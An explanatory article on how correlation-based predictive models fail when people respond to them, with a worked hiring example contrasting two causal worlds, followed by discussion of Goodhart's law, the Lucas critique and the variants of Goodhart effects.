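# How predictive models built on correlation fail when people respond to them

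## What a predictive model learns, and what it leaves out

A predictive model is a formula or computer program that estimates something unknown about a person from signals already on record. Lenders use such models to estimate who will repay a loan, universities to estimate who will graduate, and employers to estimate who will do a job well. A learning algorithm builds the model by searching for the formula that best fits past cases with known outcomes. Any signal that correlates with the outcome improves the fit, whether or not it helps produce the outcome.

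Relying on correlation is usually fine for plain forecasting. A falling barometer is a good sign of rain although it doesn't cause rain, and the weather does not react to the forecast. But when an institution uses a prediction to decide something about the people it scores, such as whom to hire or lend to, the prediction becomes a decision rule that people react to. Those people often know something about the rule, gain from a better score, and can change what the rule observes. A setting where all these conditions hold is a strategic environment. In such a setting, an association that was accurate in the training data can stop holding because people respond to the rule.

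*Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2020) describes a software company that screens job applicants with a model. One of the model's inputs is X, the number of contributions an applicant has made to open-source projects, whose code anyone may read and use. The company cares about Y, the applicant's programming skill, but can't see it on an application form, so it uses X as a proxy, or measurable substitute.

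### Observing a value and setting it

Suppose the company has records of several thousand programmers, with their contributions and a later measurement of their skill, and fits a model that makes the average squared error as small as possible. For all the programmers with exactly 40 contributions, the single guess with the smallest squared error is their average skill. With enough data and a flexible enough formula, the model's output therefore approaches

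E[Y | X = x],

the conditional expectation of Y given that X equals x. It answers the question a recruiter has: an applicant has turned up with 40 contributions, so how skilled is she likely to be?

An applicant wondering how to spend the summer has another question. If she brings her count up to 40, how skilled will she be then? The matching quantity for the whole population is

E[Y | do(X = x)],

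where "do" marks an intervention: someone sets X to the value x from outside, instead of observing that it has that value. Pearl (2009), in *Causal inference in statistics*, reads the notation as the outcome that would follow if X = x were enforced uniformly over the population, which is what a controlled experiment with random assignment of X measures. The causal effect of contributions on skill is the change in this second quantity as x changes. As *Incorporating structural uncertainty in causal decision making* (2025) puts the contrast, the conditional expectation covers only the units that happen to have X = x through natural processes, and those units may differ from the rest in other ways that affect Y.

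*Distinguishing cause from effect using observational data* (Mooij, Peters and colleagues, 2014) illustrates the difference between observing and intervening with a car that may have an empty battery, a broken starter motor, or both. To find how common empty batteries are given a broken starter, one checks the cars whose starters have failed. Finding how common they are under the intervention requires breaking the starter of every car and then checking the batteries.

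### Where an association comes from

Researchers describe such situations with structural equations. Each variable gets an equation that lists what determines it, including a noise term U for everything outside the model. If skill leads people to contribute, the equations are

Y := U_Y and X := g(Y, U_X),

where the sign := means that the left side takes its value from the right side, and not the other way round. A causal graph is a drawing of the same information, with an arrow from each input to the variable it helps determine, here Y → X. An intervention on X deletes the equation for X, puts X := x in its place and leaves every other equation alone. On the graph, the arrows into X disappear.

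We can now go through the possible sources of an association between contributions and skill, using the list that Mooij and colleagues give for any pair of variables.

Contributing (X) may make people more skilled programmers (Y), so that X → Y. If nothing else connects the two, programmers with 40 contributions are as skilled on average as the whole population would be if everyone had made 40. X is a causal feature, an input to the model that changes the outcome when it is changed.

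Skill may instead lead people to contribute. Replacing the equation for X then does not change Y := U_Y, so E[Y | do(X = x)] equals the population average E[Y] for every x. Contributions still help predict skill, but changing them does not change skill, so they are a non-causal feature.

A hidden common cause can also produce the correlation. People who love programming practise a lot, which makes them skilled, and they also like to publish their work. Making them publish more or less would not change their skill. *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022) gives a clearer example from genetics, in which two genes both predict a trait, one because it causes the trait and the other because it shares a cause with it. Knocking out the first gene reduces the trait, but knocking out the second has no effect. A model that only has to predict the trait can use either gene.

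Selection is the least obvious source of correlation. Suppose that contributions and skill were unrelated among programmers at large, but the company's records cover only people it hired, and it used to hire anyone with either a long list of contributions or a brilliant interview. Employees with few contributions must then have interviewed brilliantly, so in the records a short list goes with high skill, entirely because of how the company hired. Mooij and colleagues give the example of a mechanic who sees only cars that won't start. If the battery turns out to be fine, the starter is probably broken, although neither part affects the other. They warn that the order of selecting and intervening matters. A mechanic who changes the batteries of cars already in the garage does nothing to the starters. But if someone had put a fresh battery in every car beforehand, nearly all the cars that reached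 the garage would have broken starters, even though the new batteries had not affected any starter.

An association is spurious if it arises in any way other than through the signal causing the outcome. The term is misleading, because the association is real and a larger sample will confirm it. In actual hiring data, the association probably has several sources. Contributing teaches people something, skilled people contribute more, and these two effects reinforce each other. With such a mixture, E[Y | X = x] would typically rise with x more steeply than E[Y | do(X = x)] does, so anyone who read the first as the second would be right about the direction of the effect of extra contributions but would overestimate its size.

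In general, the company can't tell from its records which case it is in. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (2021) notes that X → Y, Y → X and a common cause can all produce the same set of joint distributions over two variables, so no amount of data on X and Y alone will distinguish them without further assumptions. Pearl makes the same point with medicine, where the joint distribution of symptoms and diseases doesn't show whether curing the symptoms would cure the disease.

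With extra assumptions, one can do a little better. Mooij and colleagues tested methods that infer the direction of causation from detailed patterns in the data. They used 100 pairs of variables whose causal direction they took as known, such as altitude and temperature at weather stations. One of the best methods was right in 63 percent of cases, plus or minus 10 percentage points, compared with 50 percent for random guessing. The methods also assumed that there was no common cause, selection or feedback, all of which an employer would worry about.

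### Three ways to misuse a correct model

E[Y | X = x] correctly describes past programmers under every one of these causal graphs, and a model that estimates it well is not at fault, because the estimate is not a claim about causal effects. The error occurs when somebody uses the estimate for a purpose that requires knowing the causal effect, or that requires the description to stay true after people have reacted to it.

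An analyst can mistake a regression coefficient for a causal effect. In *Strategic Instrumental Variable Regression*, Harris, Ngo and colleagues (2021) built a partly simulated set of university applicants in which a student's score on the SAT, the American admissions test, had no effect on later college grades. Both depended on the student's background, which was not in the data. Ordinary regression still estimated an effect of the SAT on grades, because the coefficient absorbed part of the influence of background. The result is not evidence about the real SAT, since the researchers set the effect to zero themselves, but it shows that ordinary regression can produce this error without any sign of it. An official in that simulated world who relied on the regression and paid for test coaching would not raise college grades.

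A deployer can wrongly assume that an association will hold once a decision rule is based on it. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) starts from the finding that children do better at school when there are more books in their parents' home. A school could in theory use the number of books to choose its pupils. But books are cheap, and parents who learn that the number counts can buy books nobody reads. The school may know that owning books is only a sign of a certain kind of home, not the cause of better results. Its error is to expect the sign to stay reliable once parents are rewarded for producing it. Hardt and colleagues connect this problem with Goodhart's law, the maxim that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

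Predictive models can also lead to bad advice for the people they assess. Some systems recommend changes to the applicants they reject, which researchers call recourse. A common method, the counterfactual explanation, looks for the smallest or easiest change to an applicant's features that would have led to acceptance. König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, tested this on a partly simulated hiring problem. The model predicted programming skill from causes of skill, such as a university degree, and from activity on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. The counterfactual method recommended only changes to applicants' GitHub profiles, such as adding more commits (saved changes to code). So did a more elaborate method that accounted for causal relations among the features but not for their relation to skill. The original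 model accepted applicants who followed this advice, but almost none of them became qualified. A method designed to improve skill itself recommended getting a degree or gaining experience, which takes far more effort.

The simulation's designers specified its causal structure, so the near-zero improvement follows almost directly from the set-up. The simulation does show that widely used advice software picks the useless action when that action is easier. König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*, point out that tools already exist to generate daily commits automatically. If many applicants use them, the company's next model will give GitHub activity little weight, and people who followed the advice may be rejected again.

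### Cartwright's life insurance

The philosopher Nancy Cartwright gave the general argument in *Causal Laws and Effective Strategies* (1979), long before machine learning made it pressing. The paper begins with a letter from TIAA, a company that sold insurance to college teachers. TIAA conceded that it would not be true that she would live longer if she bought a policy, but said that people it insured lived longer on average than people insured by ordinary commercial companies. Both statements can be true. The second is what Cartwright calls a law of association, a statement of how often two things occur together. Whether buying a policy is an effective strategy for living longer depends on causal laws.

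Decision theorists at the time often counted a strategy S as effective for a goal G whenever P(G | S) was greater than P(G), that is, when the goal was more probable given the strategy. By that test buying the policy is an effective way to prolong one's life. To see what goes wrong, let K₁, K₂ and so on be the possible combinations of all the other causes of a long life, such as good health and sensible habits. Ordinary probability theory gives

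P(G | S) = Σ P(G | S, Kⱼ) P(Kⱼ | S).

The last factor is the trouble. Healthy combinations are more common among TIAA's customers than among people in general, so the sum gives them extra weight, and the policy looks good because of the company it keeps. Cartwright's remedy is to weight each combination by P(Kⱼ), its frequency whether or not people buy the policy, and to ask whether

Σ P(G | S, Kⱼ) P(Kⱼ) > Σ P(G | Kⱼ) P(Kⱼ).

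If the policy makes no difference to people with the same health and habits, the two sides are equal and the apparent benefit disappears.

Holding other causes fixed requires already knowing what they are, and holding the wrong thing fixed can create or destroy an effect. Cartwright's example is the graduate school at Berkeley, which was accused of discriminating against women. The overall disparity largely vanished when statisticians compared men and women who had applied to the same department, because women tended to apply to departments that rejected most applicants. Most readers accept that as a defence. They would not accept it if the disparity had vanished when applicants were sorted by roller-skating ability, and the only difference is that applying to a crowded department causes rejection and skating doesn't. Cartwright concludes that two worlds could share all their laws of association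 and still differ in their causal laws.

Thirty years later, in *How To Do Things With Causes*, Cartwright (2009) called her old argument badly flawed, though she kept its conclusion that associations alone do not separate good strategies from bad ones. The argument had supposed that people bring about a change as an experimenter would, with everything else held still. When California cut class sizes across the state, it suddenly needed many more teachers and classrooms than it had, and reading scores did not rise as hoped. How a change is made can also help. Her husband, the philosopher Stuart Hampshire, was retiring from Oxford with an offer from Stanford when he told her that he would live longer if he bought TIAA insurance. She thinks he was right, because he would buy it by becoming a professor in California.

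Her later view fits the hiring example better than her earlier one. An applicant can reach 40 contributions by writing code for two years or by running a script for an evening, and the count means something different in each case. So the company needs both a causal graph and some account of which method applicants will use.

### The best response

The usual account is a simple piece of economics. Let x stand for a person's features as they would be without the rule, and x′ for the features she might present instead. The decision rule f gives her the benefit f(x′). Moving from x to x′ has a manipulation cost, c(x, x′), in money, time or effort, measured in the same units as the benefit. Her best response is the x′ that

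maximises f(x′) − c(x, x′).

In the version Hardt and colleagues use, f is +1 for acceptance and −1 for rejection, so turning a rejection into an acceptance is worth 2. Someone the rule already accepts changes nothing. A rejected person looks for the lowest-cost change to her features that would get her accepted, and makes it if the cost is below 2. If the company accepts anyone with 40 contributions, an applicant with 35 will probably add five more, and an applicant with none may not bother. Apart from the limit on cost, a counterfactual explanation performs the same search for the applicant, which is why it so readily suggests changing the GitHub profile.

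When the benefit rises smoothly with the score, everyone raises their score a little. Harris and colleagues assume a linear rule and subtract a²/2 from a person's benefit for an amount of effort a. If a single feature has weight θ in the rule and each unit of effort raises it by e, the person gains θea − a²/2. This is greatest at a = θe, so the feature rises by θe². A heavier weight therefore draws more effort, and someone whose effort is twice as effective raises the feature four times as much. If that effectiveness is unrelated to skill, so are the changes in ranking it produces.

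Few applicants calculate their best response before they apply for a job, and many know the company's rule only by rumour. The main results of Miller and colleagues need only approximate best responses, in which people obtain some fixed fraction of the greatest net gain available to them. Not knowing the rule is less of a problem than it seems, since outsiders can often work out a secret rule by watching whom it accepts, as Hardt and colleagues note. The model is still crude, and all its predictions depend on the cost function, which the company has to guess.

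The formula does not include Y. An applicant who follows it will write her contributions herself or have a script produce them, whichever raises her score with less effort, and her score will be the same whether or not she becomes a better programmer.

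## A worked example: the same data, two different outcomes

An applicant's best response is the same whether contributing builds skill or only reflects it, but the distinction matters a great deal to the company. A numerical version of the hiring example, simple enough to check by hand, shows how much.

Y is a programmer's skill, measured in standard deviations from the average. X is the programmer's number of contributions, measured in tens above or below the average of 40, so X = 2 means 60 contributions and X = −1 means 30. All the variables are Gaussian (they follow bell curves), and each noise term has mean 0 and is independent of the cause in its equation.

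### Two worlds with the same records

In World A, skill leads people to contribute. Y has mean 0 and variance 1, and

X := Y + U, where U is noise of variance 1.

The variance of X is 1 + 1 = 2. The covariance of X and Y is 1, because U adds nothing to it. The best slope for predicting Y from X is the covariance divided by the variance of X, or 1/2, so the best prediction is X/2. Its error is Y − (Y + U)/2 = (Y − U)/2, so the average squared error is (1 + 1)/4 = 0.5. Guessing average skill for everybody would give an average squared error of 1. The correlation between X and Y is 1/√(2 × 1), or 0.71.

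In World B, contributing builds skill. X has mean 0 and variance 2, and

Y := X/2 + V, where V is noise of variance 0.5.

Now the variance of Y is 2/4 + 0.5 = 1, and the covariance of X and Y is 2/2 = 1. The best prediction of Y is again X/2, with error V of variance 0.5 and a correlation of 0.71.

The two worlds produce the same data because World B is World A with cause and effect reversed. Mooij and colleagues give formulas for reversing any linear Gaussian model. If the cause has variance σ², and the effect is α times the cause plus noise of variance τ², the reversed equation has slope ασ²/(α²σ² + τ²). World A has α = σ² = τ² = 1, so their formulas give a reversed slope of 1/2 and a noise variance of 1/2, the values used in World B.

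Means, variances and covariance completely describe a pair of jointly Gaussian variables, so X and Y have the same joint distribution in both worlds. Only an intervention can distinguish the two worlds. E[Y | do(X = x)] is 0 for every x in World A and x/2 in World B.

### Publishing the rule

Suppose the company publishes its rule and offers salaries that rise one for one with predicted skill. Each extra unit of X then raises an applicant's salary by b = 0.5. Moving from X to X′ takes effort equivalent to losing (X′ − X)²/(2g) in salary, where g is larger for people who find it easier to change their count. This is the effort model of Harris and colleagues with g in place of e². The applicant therefore does best by raising X by gb.

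Half the applicants have g = 0 and don't change their contributions, perhaps because they have never heard of the rule or have no time to spare. The other half have g = 8. The split is unrelated to skill or past contributions. Shavit, Edelman and Axelrod (2020), in *Causal Strategic Linear Regression*, make a similar assumption, that only some fraction of people study the rule and respond to it. With b = 0.5 the shifts are 0 and 4, so each person in the second group adds 40 contributions. This raises her predicted skill by 2, and the effort subtracts 4²/16 = 1, for a net gain of 1.

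In World A, nobody's skill changes. For people who did not respond, the squared error is still 0.5. For those who responded, predictions are now 2 too high on average, so their squared error is 0.5 + 2² = 4.5. The average over both groups is 2.5, and the company would do better to guess the average skill for everyone than to use the model. The shift is 0 or 4 with equal chances, so it has variance 4, and X′ has variance 2 + 4 = 6. The covariance of X′ with skill is still 1, so the correlation falls to 1/√6, or 0.41.

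In World B, people learn from the 40 extra contributions. Their skill rises by 4/2 = 2, as much as the prediction does, so the error is still V. Half the applicants gain 2 and half gain nothing, so mean skill rises by 1. The correlation rises to 3/√12, or 0.87, because X′ has variance 6, skill now has variance 6/4 + 0.5 = 2, and their covariance is 3.

| | Before the rule, both worlds | After, World A | After, World B |
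|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of X | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Mean prediction | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Mean skill | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Squared error of the rule | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Squared error of guessing mean skill | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Correlation of X and skill | 0.71 | 0.41 | 0.87 |

The first two rows are the same in both worlds, even after the company publishes the rule. A recruiter who watches the new applications come in sees contributions and predicted skill go up, but she can't tell from them whether the applicants are more skilled. She finds out when somebody measures the skill of the people who responded to the rule, which may be months after the company hired them.

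### Why more data would not have helped

The usual way to check a model is to fit it to some of the records and test how well it predicts the rest. Here the company would get a squared error of 0.5 in either world. This test correctly measures accuracy, but only on people who had no reason to respond to the rule. A bigger or more flexible model would not help, because in both worlds skill given X is Gaussian with mean X/2 and variance 0.5, so no formula using X alone can have an expected squared error below 0.5.

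Collecting more records of the same kind doesn't help an analyst tell World A from World B, because any set of records is equally probable in both. If she starts out thinking the two worlds equally likely, she should still think so after seeing records from a million programmers. In *The relative value of interventional and observational samples*, Lungu, Dhir and colleagues (2026) prove a more general version, in which the analyst doesn't know the slope or the variances and starts with a probability for each possible graph. As the data grow without limit, she can rule out the graph in which the two variables are unrelated, but her probability for the true direction settles at a value below 1 that depends on her prior beliefs. When she adds data from interventions, that probability approaches 1 exponentially fast.

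There are exceptions, and World A falls under one of them. In a linear Gaussian model whose noise terms all have equal variance, observational data can reveal the causal direction. The noise variances are 1 and 1 in World A and 2 and 0.5 in World B, so an analyst who knew that the variances were equal could conclude that skill causes contributions, but it is hard to see how she would know. The equality even depends on the units, since counting contributions singly instead of in tens would raise the noise variance of X in World A from 1 to 100.

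Non-Gaussian noise and curved relationships are more promising clues. Either can make a simple equation fit in one causal direction but not the other, and the methods that Mooij and colleagues tested look for this difference. A company that relied on these methods would be basing its salary decisions on the shape of the noise.

### Uniform and unequal shifts

The error in World A rose by 2, from 0.5 to 2.5. Each prediction moved by half the person's shift, either 0 or 2. The increase in error is the average of the squares of these movements, which equals the square of their mean (1) plus their variance (1).

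The company can easily remove the first part by subtracting 1 from every prediction, since predictions are too high by 1 on average. Subtracting a constant does not change how people respond, because the constant does not appear in the formula gb. The error falls to 1.5, which is still worse than guessing. Predictions are now 1 too high for people who responded and 1 too low for people who didn't, and the company can't tell which people responded.

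Now suppose everybody has g = 4, the same average as before. Each applicant raises X by 2, so every prediction rises by 1. The error is 1.5 at first, but lowering the intercept by 1 returns it to the original 0.5. The correlation stays at 0.71 throughout because everyone has moved the same distance and the order of applicants is unchanged. The unequal shifts, by contrast, badly scramble the order. A randomly chosen person who responded has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who didn't about 98 percent of the time, although the two groups are equally skilled.

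So the lasting harm comes from differences in how far people move. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, find the same in their model, which also has a linear rule and quadratic costs. When everyone finds manipulation equally easy, behaviour shifts uniformly and predictive performance does not suffer, though they add that people can still waste a lot of effort. In the example with g = 4, each applicant spends 2²/8 = 0.5 on extra contributions, and after the company lowers the intercept, her salary is what it would have been if nobody had made them. She would be worse off if she alone stopped, since she would save 0.5 but lose 1 in salary.

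Björkegren and colleagues measured how unequal people are in practice. They paid 1,557 smartphone owners in Kenya to change how they used their phones, for instance by sending more texts, and estimated how easily each could do it. A person at the 90th percentile found it 2.5 times easier than a person at the 10th. We can roughly match that ratio in World A, while keeping the average at 4, if half the applicants have a g of 2.3 and the other half 5.7. After the company corrects the intercept, the error is about 0.68. The model loses accuracy, but much less than it does with the split between 0 and 8, and it is still worth using.

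The damage depends on the weight the rule gives the feature as well as on the ratio. A person shifts by gb, which moves her prediction by gb² and adds g²b⁴ to the squared error, so doubling b multiplies the damage by sixteen. This is how errors in simulations can become absurdly large. In one simulation by Björkegren and colleagues, the most predictive of three features had a weight of about 3 and was also the easiest to change, and some people could change it ten times more easily than others. Ordinary regression had a squared error of 0.27 while behaviour stayed fixed and 3,961 once people responded. For the same reason, a company may do better by giving a feature less weight than a fit to the training data would. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, derive this policy from the fact that data become less informative as decisions depend on them more.

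### A hidden common cause, and mixtures

World A has skill causing contributions, but it doesn't need to. Let Z be love of programming, which the company does not record, with variance 1.25. Suppose that

X := Z + noise of variance 0.75, and Y := 0.8Z + noise of variance 0.2,

with the two noise terms independent of each other. X has variance 1.25 + 0.75 = 2. Y has variance 0.64 × 1.25 + 0.2 = 1, and the covariance is 0.8 × 1.25 = 1. These are the same records for a third time. When applicants add contributions to raise their scores, they don't come to love programming any more than they did, so Z stays put and Y with it. Every number in the World A column of the table follows as before.

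Shavit and colleagues give an example from car insurance. Insurers often charge less to drivers who have taken a driving course. Perhaps only careful people sign up, so carefulness is the hidden cause of both taking the course and having fewer accidents. In that case, a careless driver who takes the course for the discount will have as many accidents as before. Or perhaps the course teaches people to drive safely, and the discount reduces accidents by encouraging more people to take it. In both cases, an insurer looking at past customers would find fewer accidents among those who took the course.

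The case with a common cause resembles World A only if people can't change that cause. *Discovering Optimal Scoring Mechanisms in Causal Strategic Prediction* (2023) states this as a condition of pure gaming. If Z were hours of practice instead of love of programming, an applicant might practise more and raise X by 4. Her skill would go up by 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 but her predicted skill by only 2, so the rule would underestimate her skill.

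Real hiring data probably mix these cases. Suppose that contributing does teach people something, so that a unit of X raises skill by c, and that hidden causes account for the rest of the association. Past data still give a slope of 1/2. A person who raises X by S raises her predicted skill by S/2 and her actual skill by cS, a gap of (1/2 − c)S. With half the shifts at 0 and half at 4, the average of S² is 8, so the squared error after the rule is

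0.5 + 8(1/2 − c)².

Setting c to 0 gives an error of 2.5, as in World A, and setting it to 1/2 gives 0.5, as in World B. At c = 1/4, the error is 1.0 and mean skill rises by 0.5. The rule has made people better programmers, but its error has doubled. Its accuracy depends on the gap between the regression slope and the causal effect, and the company knows only the slope.

### What the example assumes

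The rule is linear, the cost is quadratic, and the people who respond know the rule. *Causal Strategic Classification* (2023) describes a similar set-up for yes-or-no decisions as common in the field, with the further assumption that everyone knows the cost function. The paper needs that assumption because its learner tries to account for how people respond. The company in this example doesn't try to, so it makes no difference that it doesn't know g.

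Quadratic costs imply that doubling the reward doubles the shift. The Kenyan experiment can test this because the researchers randomly assigned rewards of different sizes. In *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) found that behaviour changed roughly linearly with the reward, although people seemed to react less to penalties, for which there were few observations. They call quadratic costs a reasonable if imperfect approximation. However, sending more texts for a week is very different from building a record as a programmer, where the first ten contributions may well be harder than the next ten.

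A linear reward suits salaries better than decisions to hire or reject. With a pass mark, the applicants who respond would bunch just above it, and the shifts and errors would be different. Those applicants would still gain skill in World B but not in World A.

The example also assumes that g is independent of skill. If good programmers could add contributions more easily than bad ones, the response would carry information about skill, and the results in World A would be better than the table shows. If people with more spare time could add them more easily, and those people were less skilled on average, the results would be worse. World B also assumes that programmers learn as much from contributions made for the sake of a salary as they did from the ones in the old records. That assumption fails for an applicant who uses a script, and World A applies instead.

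## Goodhart's law and the Lucas critique

In the 1970s, governments and central banks based policy on relations between money, prices and output that they had estimated from past data, and many of those relations then broke down. Charles Goodhart, an adviser at the Bank of England, summed this up in a joke that became famous as Goodhart's law, and the American economist Robert Lucas explained it in a theoretical essay.

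### Goodhart's statement

The joke came out of a failure of Goodhart's own work. Goodhart (1997) recalls in *Whither Now?* that the Bank had asked him whether the demand for money, or how much money people would hold, was predictable from incomes, prices and interest rates. He and a colleague found a fairly stable relation for both a narrow measure of money, M1, and a broad one, M3, which includes interest-bearing deposits. The Bank used this result as one argument for ending direct controls on bank credit. If people reliably held less money when interest rates rose, the Bank could steer the money supply with interest rates alone.

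The Bank lifted the controls in 1971, and the relation for M3 soon failed. Hacche (1974), in *The demand for money in the United Kingdom*, fitted equations to data from 1963 to 1971 and used them to predict the next ten quarters. M3 grew faster than predicted in nine of them, and the error was statistically significant in eight. For M1, only two of the ten errors were significant. Hacche blamed the reform, because banks had begun to compete for large deposits by offering better interest rates, which made the deposits counted in M3 more attractive to hold. Goodhart adds that some borrowers could arguably profit by taking a bank loan and depositing the money, which would raise M3 without anyone spending more.

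Other countries had similar trouble. According to *Goodhart's law* (2018), an encyclopedia entry by Goodhart, each central bank tended to target whichever measure of money had so far had the steadiest relation with incomes. By 1975 many of these relations had broken down, and the worst failures seemed to be in the measures that central banks had chosen. In *Problems of Monetary Management* (reprinted 1984), a paper for a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in July 1975, Goodhart proposed the law that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon ...".

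Goodhart later described this as a throwaway line based on limited observation. Some of the pattern would have appeared anyway, because the steadiest of several relations owes part of its record to luck and should do worse once it is chosen. But luck alone would make it about as unreliable as the others, not the worst of them.

The better-known version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who was writing about examination performance in 1997 (Parker, Parsons and Azevedo, *Goodhart's Law*). Goodhart's original differs in substance because it is about a relation between two variables. M3 still measured deposits accurately, but its relation to incomes and interest rates had changed. The banks competed for deposits because the Bank had allowed them to, not to raise M3, since nobody paid them for a higher figure. Strathern's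 version fits schools better, because schools do want high marks. The essay *goodhart as epistemologist* adds that Goodhart can't have meant that targets are a bad idea in general, given his job.

### Lucas's argument

Lucas (1976), in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, was writing about the large statistical models that economists used both to forecast the economy and to compare policies. In simplified form, such a model is an equation

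yₜ₊₁ = F(yₜ, xₜ, θ, eₜ),

where y is the state of the economy, x stands for policies such as tax rates, e is random shocks and θ is a set of numbers estimated from past data. To compare two policies, an economist puts each one in place of x and calculates what happens to y. The comparison is valid only if θ stays the same under both policies.

Lucas argued that it generally would not. The numbers in θ describe how people behave, such as how much of an extra pound of income they spend. People's behaviour depends on what they expect, including what they expect the government to do. A new policy can change those expectations, so people change their decision rules, and θ changes too. Treating θ as fixed assumes that expectations stay the same however much the policy changes. Lucas stressed that more accurate estimation would not solve the problem, because even an economist who knew the true θ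 under the old policy would have the wrong θ for the new one.

The classic case, as Ljungqvist (2018) notes in *Lucas Critique*, is the Phillips curve, the tendency of unemployment to be low when inflation is high. In Lucas's model, a seller who sees the price of her product rise can't tell whether demand for it has gone up or all prices have. She assumes a bit of each and produces somewhat more. Total output is therefore above its trend by

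k × (actual inflation − expected inflation).

Suppose k is 0.5 and sellers have come to expect inflation of 2 percent. In the records, years with 6 percent inflation have output 2 percent above trend. A government might conclude that it can keep output that high by aiming for 6 percent inflation every year. Once sellers expect 6 percent, output is 0.5 × (6 − 6) = 0 percent above trend, while inflation remains at 6 percent. The slope k can also change. If policy makes the general price level more erratic, sellers attribute more of any price rise to general inflation and respond to it less.

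A policy can also have a larger effect than the old data suggest. Economists who estimated the effect of a tax credit for investment had assumed that firms would expect any change to be permanent. The standard forecast is correct if firms do expect this, but a firm that expects the credit to end soon has a reason to invest now. Lucas calculated a response about 4.5 times as large as the standard estimate for a credit that was off for five years on average and then on for one, though he thought a more realistic model of delays would reduce the ratio.

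Lucas accepted that the models were good at short-term forecasting, but argued that this was no evidence that they could evaluate policies. Forecasters ignored data from before 1947, refitted their equations often, and adjusted the intercepts when recent predictions had been too high or too low. These habits let them follow θ as it drifted, which is a sensible way to predict the next few quarters but doesn't help predict how θ would change under a policy nobody has tried. The hiring company has the same problem, since its model has a squared error of 0.5 on past programmers whether or not contributing builds skill.

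Lucas's argument applies to the hiring example. In World A, the equation X := Y + U is a decision rule that describes how much people contribute when no salary depends on their contributions. The company's slope of 1/2 follows from this equation. When the company publishes its rule, half the applicants contribute more, and the slope for predicting skill from contributions falls to 1/6 (a covariance of 1 divided by a variance of 6). In World B, people's decisions about contributing change just as much, but the slope stays at 1/2 (3/6) because the company's prediction relies on the equation for how people learn, which is not a decision rule. Lucas concluded that any change in policy would alter the structure of an econometric model, but he assumed the model consisted of decision rules.

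Goodhart thinks it ridiculous to suppose that everyone knows the true model of the economy, but he mostly accepts that people don't keep making the same systematic mistake forever. That is enough to make an old relation unreliable. Predicting the new relation requires people to understand more. Lucas thought it possible only when the government follows a settled rule that people understand, and he concluded that policy makers who want to forecast citizens' responses must take them into their confidence. Goodhart and Hennessy modelled the problem formally in 2023.

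Goodhart thinks his law contains the core of Lucas's critique but is somewhat broader, because officials respond to targets too. Once they set a target, they want to show that they have met it, so they may change their own behaviour or overlook manipulation by the people they regulate.

### Four ways for a proxy to fail

People now use "Goodhart's law" for so many kinds of failure that Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, sorted them into four variants. A Goodhart effect occurs when optimisation destroys the statistical relationship between the proxy, M, and the goal, G. Manheim and Garrabrant call whoever uses the proxy the regulator.

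The regressional variant needs only a noisy proxy, M = G + noise, because selecting for a high M also selects for high noise. World A before the company publishes its rule is an exact case, with X = Y + U. The top 1 percent of programmers by contributions average 78 contributions, or X = 3.77. Half of that is noise, so their average skill is only 1.88, whereas the top 1 percent by skill would have averaged 2.67. This shortfall appears before anyone has responded to the rule. It is the same in World B, because the result of choosing among people as they already are does not depend on what causes what.

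The company's model allows for this effect by predicting a skill of X/2, or 1.88, which is correct on average. Manheim and Garrabrant are right that no choice of measure avoids the regressional effect, but a well-fitted regression includes it in the prediction.

In the extremal variant, selection leads to values of the proxy so extreme that the old relationship no longer holds. The formula may have been an approximation that worked only in the usual range, such as a straight line fitted to part of a curve, or conditions may be different at the extremes. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of wind gauges that read too low in winds stronger than they were built for, so the measured speed no longer has its usual relation to the damage. In hiring, records of people with up to 80 contributions would be a poor guide to someone with 5,000, who might have spent years correcting spelling mistakes.

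The causal variant requires an intervention by the regulator. A teacher who directly raises her pupils' marks makes the marks useless as a measure of what they learned. The regulator can also break the relationship between the metric M and the goal G by acting on a common cause of both, or on a variable that lies between them. This can happen even when the regulator understands the effect of the intervention. A company that builds many windmills in a windy place may know that they slow the wind, but the windmills will still spoil the relationship that made the place look attractive.

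In the adversarial variant, the relationship collapses because of an agent whose goals differ from the regulator's. When the regulator has created the agent's motive by offering a reward, Manheim and Garrabrant call it a cobra effect, after a possibly legendary episode in colonial India in which the British authorities paid for dead cobras and people began to breed them. The reward adds M to the agent's existing goals, and the agent then finds a way of raising M that the regulator had not considered. This is close to an applicant's best response in the hiring example. A cobra effect can also occur when the agents only select. A recruitment agency that earns a fee for each hire might put forward only the people with the longest lists of contributions, which makes the regressional problem worse even though no programmer has changed anything.

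In World A, publishing the rule produces a cobra effect. The top 1 percent now average 114 contributions, and the model predicts an average skill of 3.71 for them. Their actual average is 1.71, so the prediction, which was accurate before, is now too high by 2. The group's average skill has fallen only slightly, from 1.88, because nearly everyone in it responded to the rule and raised their contributions by the same amount. A company that hires the higher-scoring half of its applicants loses much more. The average skill of its hires falls from 0.56 to 0.21, because the rule now mainly separates people who responded to it from people who did not.

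The extremal variant can occur at the same time. A count of 114 is more than five standard deviations above the old average, so the company has almost no records of people with counts that high. Even in World B, its prediction for them is right only if the relationship stays linear up to that count.

Goodhart's own case is hard to classify. The Bank's reform changed the relationship, as in the causal variant, but through the decisions of banks. Manheim and Garrabrant acknowledge that their categories do not match what the law originally described.

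### Selecting harder

In World A before the rule, the correlation between contributions and skill is 0.71 overall, 0.30 within the top 1 percent by contributions and 0.25 within the top 0.1 percent. As selection gets stricter, the number of contributions becomes less useful for telling the remaining people apart, but their average skill still rises, from 1.88 in the top 1 percent to 2.38 in the top 0.1 percent. This depends on the noise being Gaussian.

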